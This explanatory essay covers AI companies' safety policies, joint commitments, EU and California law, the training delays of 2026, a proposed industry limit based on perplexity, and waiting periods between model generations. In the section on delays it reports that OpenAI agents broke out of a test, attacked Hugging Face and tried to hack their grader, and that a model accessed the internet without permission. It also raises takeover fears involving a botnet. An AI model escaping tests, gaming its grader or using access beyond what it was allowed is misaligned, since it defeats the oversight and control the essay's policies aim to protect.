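AI may soon make researchers easier to replace. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision.

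In the example of the twelve specialists, suppose software could do most of the work of anyone who left, so that each empty post cost the company $20,000 a month instead of $100,000. If all twelve left, the company would lose about $1.6 million and would still do better by keeping the $3 million contract. The specialists could no longer stop the contract, even though they were as united as before.

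Anthropic's figure is weak evidence that this has happened. The company used its own models to rate its own work, it has an interest in appearing advanced, and the figure covers one company over six months. Leading a quarter of the work also does not mean that Claude could replace a quarter of the researchers, because people still had to supervise it, and the company may depend on them more as Claude does more.

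Automation could therefore give the power to refuse to fewer people. If the company needed only three supervisors, and each empty post cost it $1.5 million a month because nobody else could check the software's work, two of them could make it give up the contract, and two people can agree more easily than eight. But the company could also choose its three supervisors for their loyalty and pay them enough to stay loyal.

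DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they should form a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

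## Safety promises made by AI companies

Google's staff won a promise about weapons in 2018, and Google withdrew it less than seven years later. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published more detailed promises about how they will handle dangerous models. Most of these are voluntary too, but laws in the European Union and California now give them some legal force.

### How a safety policy works

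In a *safety policy*, a company says in advance what it will do about models that could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy usually starts with a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic training make a biological weapon. The company then explains how it will test for that ability, which safeguards it will need once a model has it, and what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

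OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A *Critical* model could open up new ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A group of the company's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

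OpenAI had to apply these rules to its model Astra in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was Critical. The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

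On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release. OpenAI changed its behaviour because of the policy, but it also wrote the threshold, judged the results and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. The rules on automated research deal with recursive self-improvement.

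Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means that one year brings two years' progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

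In July Anthropic added that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of progress rises. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would look normal and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It argues that the trend might then continue. But the company would still be relying heavily on AI to do its research, and progress could jump once the chips arrived.

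Anthropic has no fixed test for this threshold. Its experts gather evidence and write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals already create the same danger, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. An outside reviewer must examine the report if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

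Anthropic divides the safeguards into two lists. The first covers what it expects to do whatever its rivals do, such as logging all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. The second covers what it thinks every frontier developer should do. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that its own chief executive couldn't misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet this more demanding list on its own.

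Anthropic sets out its shorter-term goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that these goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its own safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it reached this goal in October, almost three months early.

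If the safeguards are missing, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If even one competitor with such a model cannot make that argument, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

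### Promises the companies made together

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, labeling sound and images made by AI, and publishing what their models can and can't do.

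Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies didn't all accept the same wording. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company catching up with the leaders could release a model much stronger than its last one without having to test it.

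At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised to stop in some circumstances. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety policy, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the signatories had no common limit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted 20 signatories. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no policy. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, hadn't signed.

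Companies have faced only criticism for breaking the Seoul promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating them by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

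- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor assess the same thing;
- appoint a board committee to oversee the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

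The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed.

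| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies | 20 companies | Six companies |
| Promise to stop | None | Yes, at thresholds each company sets | None |
| Outside checks | Outside testing of models, but nobody checks compliance | None required | An auditor for each company |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

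### How well they kept their word

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which staff can access its model's weights. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

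The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple scored 13. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. They did much worse on protecting their models from theft, for which eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share safety information privately with the US government.

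These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that kept it secret would have scored zero. Companies that made no sound or image models automatically passed the questions about labelling them, which helped raise the average on that commitment to 92 per cent. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84 per cent.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already followed more of the promised practices before they signed.

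*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

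Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development. It was often unclear who could order a pause. The scores don't measure companies' behavior, which can be more or less careful than their policies suggest. The scores cover the policies as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

Companies often revise their policies, and readers can't easily follow the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and found that 75 per cent of the changes traced had weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the significant changes, the company's own account of the revision didn't make clear what had changed and in which direction, or for 30 per cent if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Companies were more likely to leave out a change that weakened a commitment (70 per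 cent) than one that strengthened it (52 per cent).

Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, showing every altered word. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu first used one of Anthropic's Claude models to classify the changes, then checked about a third of them individually. No other person classified them independently. The exact percentages therefore need confirmation, particularly since Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

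Companies sometimes revise their safety policies just as a model nears a threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its policy as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before. That may be true, and much of the old text dated from 2023, when the company knew less about what such models would be like. But a threshold is less useful if the company can change it when its models get close.

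Companies sometimes report their own failures. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year of its policy. In one case it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. Anthropic judged that none of the four lapses had posed more than a minimal risk, but no one outside the company could assess that judgment.

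*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors should have deep access to companies' private information, so that the public needn't rely on companies' assessments of themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their safety policies, partly because there are no standard audits.

### When a rival is less careful

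In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety policy that allows it to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

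One argument is that a company achieves little by withholding a dangerous ability that is already available elsewhere. Suppose an unprotected model has already enabled 100 criminals to carry out attacks. A second such model might enable only five more, because most people who wanted one already have it. Every company that follows can truthfully say that its model adds little. But if all the companies had held back, none of these attacks would have happened.

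Anthropic originally wrote that its rules "implicitly" required it "to temporarily pause training" if safety measures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

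Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company conceded that no rival had yet put it in this position, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited the lack of agreement about federal rules as a reason.

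The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi grants that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep its word, it was right to say so openly and in advance. He also credits the earlier policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. But he thinks Anthropic broke important promises and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He asks why anyone else should bind themselves if the company that talks most about safety can't.

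### Broken promises or conditional ones?

Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than many readers thought. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case the company would admit how dangerous AI had become overall and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 turned this exception into the main rule. Someone who had read only the main text, or had joined the company because of it, could still reasonably feel misled.

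OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes are also hard to reconcile with what they promised at Seoul. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. The companies can answer that they set the thresholds themselves and may take rivals' conduct into account, but in that case the Seoul commitments never limited them much.

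Anthropic's new policy commits the company to delay if all its competitors can show that they have contained the danger. The promise would do more good if competitors knew how to trigger it, but Anthropic doesn't name those competitors or specify the evidence it would accept, and it decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from the promise. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of making a convincing safety argument, the chance that all four do so is about 41 per cent. Anthropic would therefore be released more often than not, even though each competitor would probably be careful.

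OpenAI's exception has a different weakness. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively when companies measure their risks against their competitors'. Suppose we could grade safeguards out of ten, and two careful companies, at nine and eight, have promised only to keep theirs stronger than those of any rival that releases a dangerous model. If a careless company releases one with safeguards at three, both can drop to four. If a newcomer then releases one at one, they can drop to two. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk mustn't rise meaningfully should slow this decline, but as the example of the criminals shows, a company can often meet it by pointing out that the damage is already done.

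OpenAI's exception for competition from rivals is easier to check than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has to announce publicly when it uses it. The public would have to work out from a Risk Report that Anthropic had gone ahead because of its rivals.

Withdrawing a promise that one won't keep is more honest than leaving it in place, and it has some value to rivals too, since they could never have safely relied on a pledge that Anthropic was going to abandon under pressure. But they did lose an example they could cite when their own managers said that such pledges were unrealistic. On balance, version 3.0 looks like both a broken promise and an honest but rather weak conditional commitment.

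Anthropic can pause even when its policy doesn't require it to. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and in late November it suspended the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A single rise in the share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a unilateral pause to hurt the company much.

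### Policies with law behind them

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with extra duties for models that pose a *systemic risk*, a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Because these duties are broad, the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them.

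Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories do so. A company that refuses must prove compliance another way and can expect more questions. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories at that time.

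Under the Code's safety chapter, a company must have a safety policy and send the Commission's AI Office each update. It must also decide which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it meets that standard. As at Seoul, the company sets the standard, but it has to justify it to a regulator that can ask for evidence. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's rules on these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Meta can be fined too, because the Act applies to it even though it refused to sign the Code. So the Code has better coverage than any of the joint promises, at least for models sold in Europe.

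California relies more on rules that companies write for themselves. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety policy, follow it, and publish any significant change, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. A European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion could reach €600 million, or 3 per cent.

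Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own policy, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's own framework, which the company could change.

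New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Trump administration has tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI, so these laws may not survive in their present form.

Both state laws do more to hold companies to their safety promises than to ensure that those promises are adequate. California can fine a company that breaks a strict policy, but a company that weakens the policy first only has to publish the change and give a reason. Zhu recommends also requiring companies to list every change, because a justification can explain a revision without revealing all of it. Even with a full list, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as the law allows. The European Code reduces that incentive by specifying what a safety policy must contain, which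 is also why Meta objected to it.

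## Delaying training and agreeing on common limits

Under a safety policy, a company promises to act when a model crosses a threshold. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training on their own initiative, and OpenAI asked its rivals to accept a limit that every developer would keep.

### Waiting alone

In July, a large group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

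In August OpenAI paused part of its training while it tightened security around Astra. Lotz reports that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models after one of them accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, and he compares studying those dangers in them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models are strong enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked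 computers.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

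ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve *alignment*, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

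The company used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It has also begun to require staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers that few people can use.

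Six weeks is a large part of the few months that Amodei thinks separate the leading American developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it would lose half its lead. A lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. But it would take nearly nine such delays to gain one of the extra years that Amodei wants for alignment research.

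The delay may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since its smaller-scale research continued. If better methods triple what a given computer can achieve in a year, then a run that starts six weeks late starts with methods about 14 per cent better. A run that would have taken twelve weeks could then reach the same result in about ten fewer days. But Anthropic now makes more progress in six weeks than it used to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

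### How rivals and investors responded

No rival announced a matching delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases show that the strongest competitor was still advancing, but they are not evidence that it took advantage of the delay, because Google must have trained all or most of the models before it could have known of Anthropic's plans.

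Customers missed out on little, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, but that pause had begun only days before Amodei described it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day of his second essay, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. Several things besides the delay could explain the rise. Tech Trenches notes that a widely followed share index was adding Anthropic that day, which forces some funds to buy the stock. He also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had built with Claude's help. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after this, so some investors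 may have read the essay mainly as good news about Claude.

AI shares fell in September when Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Investors may be less worried about one company's short delay than about a general one. But two market reactions aren't enough to show this, and Anthropic's delay has not yet made any product late. The first real evidence will come when a rival releases a model that Anthropic's customers want and Anthropic can't match.

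In the same article, Connor Martin, a national security specialist, says the companies seem to see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would never wait alone. Anthropic may have waited alone because the delay also benefited the company. It said in its prospectus that it waited to protect the model's weights from theft, and a developer loses a great deal if somebody steals its best model. A delay that benefited only the public would be a harder test of restraint.

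### Too much or too little

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has long rejected Amodei's view of the danger. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developing a technology in the open makes it safe. Zuckerberg objected on grounds of liability and competition. Rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law, but neither objection prevents a company from delaying its own model when it finds a fault.

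The case against slowing is strongest when the benefits are certain and the danger is speculative. Better models help people defend computer networks, and a delay withholds those models for a definite number of weeks to prevent an accident that may never happen. The events of July weaken this argument, because agents had by then done what sceptics called speculative, though the damage was small. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, and Anthropic has an interest in looking responsible, but neither fact makes Huang or Amodei wrong.

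The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic has barely slowed. After the first essay, he compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85, while Häggström himself wants the driver to stop.

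thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to separate his reasons for rejecting a complete stop. If he would support an indefinite pause that included every country, his objection is about coverage. If he would oppose even that, he should defend his belief that companies can build such AI safely, which thezvi says the essay asserts without explaining.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

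On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit on the models themselves. He based it on perplexity, which researchers calculate from the *loss*, a model's average error in predicting a text. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

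where ln is the natural logarithm, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives the four correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.83 and a perplexity of 2.3. On average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published losses, which he calls log-perplexity. OpenAI measures them on *held-out* text, its own internal code, which it keeps out of training so that the model can't have memorised it. Microsoft published a score on the same code with OpenAI's permission.

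| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Even a small step of one decimal point represents a large amount of computing and research. OpenAI's essay proposes that developers promise not to exceed a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to developers' current methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to test models near the limit, and to have critics challenge the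 safety arguments for those models by the time anyone first uses them.

If the limit were 0.70, a developer could watch the loss fall during training and stop the run when it reached that value. This is an advantage over a limit on particular abilities, which developers often discover only after training. Researchers can also forecast the loss fairly well from smaller runs, so a company would have some warning that a planned model would cross the limit.

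Another option is to limit the number of calculations in a training run. Regulators find this simpler, and the European and Californian laws already use this measure. But developers keep getting better models from the same number of calculations. If methods improve threefold in a year, a fixed cap allows a model the next year that would previously have needed three times as much computing. For this reason, a METR researcher whom thezvi quotes, speaking for himself, prefers a limit on perplexity, which would account for better methods as well as larger computers.

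International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that nobody has said exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. These gaps matter as much as the lack of a number for the limit. The first developer to reach the limit would have the strongest reason to declare monitoring good enough, so an agreement would need someone else to make that decision.

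Altman endorsed the essay, as Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He had earlier said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The two positions are compatible if a company keeps its own safeguards whatever happens and uses the common limit only to settle how far everyone goes, but they conflict if it treats the lack of an agreement as permission to continue.

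On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a broader version. They proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would be harder to write down than a limit on perplexity, which has a formula, because there is no agreed unit for how much more intelligent than a person a system is.

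### The same text, two scores

David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, immediately objected that developers divide text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim, 2026).

Two equally good models could therefore get very different scores. For example, both might give a passage the same overall probability, for a total loss of 100. If the first developer divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss per token is 1.0. If the second divides it into 130 tokens, its model's loss per token is about 0.77. The second model would then have nearly reached a limit of 0.75, although it is no better than the first.

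OpenAI employees reasonably replied that this was not yet a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested *bits per byte*, which divides the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes. A total loss of 100 in natural-log units is about 144 bits. If the passage takes up 400 bytes, both models score 0.36 bits per byte, however their developers divide it into tokens. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because the two models use the same tokens and Microsoft had access to the same test.

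Manheim complained more broadly that rivals shouldn't have to explain why somebody else's rule needs adjusting before it is fair to them. The scores may mislead even within one company. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's published graph may not correct for the company's change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Developers would also need to agree on the test text. If OpenAI gave its internal code to every rival, they could learn how its software works and distort the result by training on the code. If OpenAI kept the code private, its rivals would have to trust its measurements. An independent organisation could hold a secret set of texts and test each model, but those texts would have to suit companies that train on different mixtures of languages, code and images.

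### What a low score leaves out

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Two of them are that developers are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. For example, a developer can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether the model can hack into a bank.

A model with lower perplexity may not even be right more often. One model might always give the correct token a probability of 0.51. Its first guess is always right, but its average loss is 0.67. A second model might give the correct token a probability of 0.99 four times out of five and 0.1 the fifth time, when its first guess is wrong. Its average loss is only 0.47. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) works out the general relationship between confidence and accuracy in such cases. This objection to Pachocki's use of the measure is weaker than it seems, because he wants to track general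 progress across large texts and doesn't claim that perplexity ranks every pair of models correctly.

He also concedes that nobody knows what loss a perfect predictor would achieve. This floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same reduction removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger jumps in intelligence, so developers would want to set the limits closer together as they approached it, but they wouldn't know where it was.

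The most serious weakness is that the measure covers only pretraining. Teaching models to reason in steps before answering has greatly increased their abilities without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stop pretraining at the limit and still make a model much more capable through later training.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Manheim's post, adds that a developer could deliberately worsen its score while barely harming the abilities it cares about, for example by leaving some text that resembles the test out of its training data. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, except by a company that sabotages its own score. A company that wants to pass the limit unnoticed has a motive to do that.

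Stein-Perlman's other objection applies to any limit on finished models. If research continues while training stops, developers store up better methods, and the first model they train after the limit ends could be a large jump in capability. He prefers limits on computing power, then delays before developers deploy new models. Manheim would begin by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

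Despite these flaws, a first limit could still be useful for a short period, alongside other measurements. Pachocki also asked for other measurements. Microsoft supports disclosing scores and has published one, but it has not accepted a limit. Anthropic's silence in November is hard to interpret. thezvi notes that a newly listed company has to be careful about what it publishes, and that Anthropic's "quiet period" ends only on 14 December. He thinks the company might face legal questions about why such an important figure wasn't in its prospectus.

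### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei prefers to slow the use of new models with a *waiting period*, like Anthropic's 14 days, which gives people time to study a new model before it helps design its successor. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps self-improvement from speeding up out of control. He describes Anthropic's rule as an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

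A waiting period has a large effect only when development is fast. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could build in a year, assuming that nobody can start work on a new generation until the previous one is available to help.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
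| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A developer that waits 90 days for each generation can complete at most about four a year, however fast its automated researchers become. With a 14-day wait, it could complete as many as 26. Häggström assumes that, after self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Over those six generations, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add 84 days, and a 90-day wait, the longest Amodei recommends, would add about a year and a half.

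Developers keep working while they wait, because they still have the previous model. If that model makes researchers twice as productive as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them two and a half times as productive, then in 14 days they do 28 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 35. They can make up the missing seven days in less than three once they can use the new model. If the new model makes them ten times as productive, they lose 112 days' worth and need about 11 days to make it up. So the rule delays research only slightly while models improve gradually, but by nearly the full 14 days when a new model is far ahead of the last. This suits the rule's purpose, and may also explain why Anthropic could adopt it at once.

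Anthropic exempts research on safety, security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides where such work ends and research on capabilities begins. The line is often unclear, as with the safety technique that later helped to produce ChatGPT. The 90 days also start only after training, so a law would have to say whether developers may use a partly trained version before training ends. And since every developer would gain by starting earlier than its rivals, one company would find it hard to keep to the 90 days alone.

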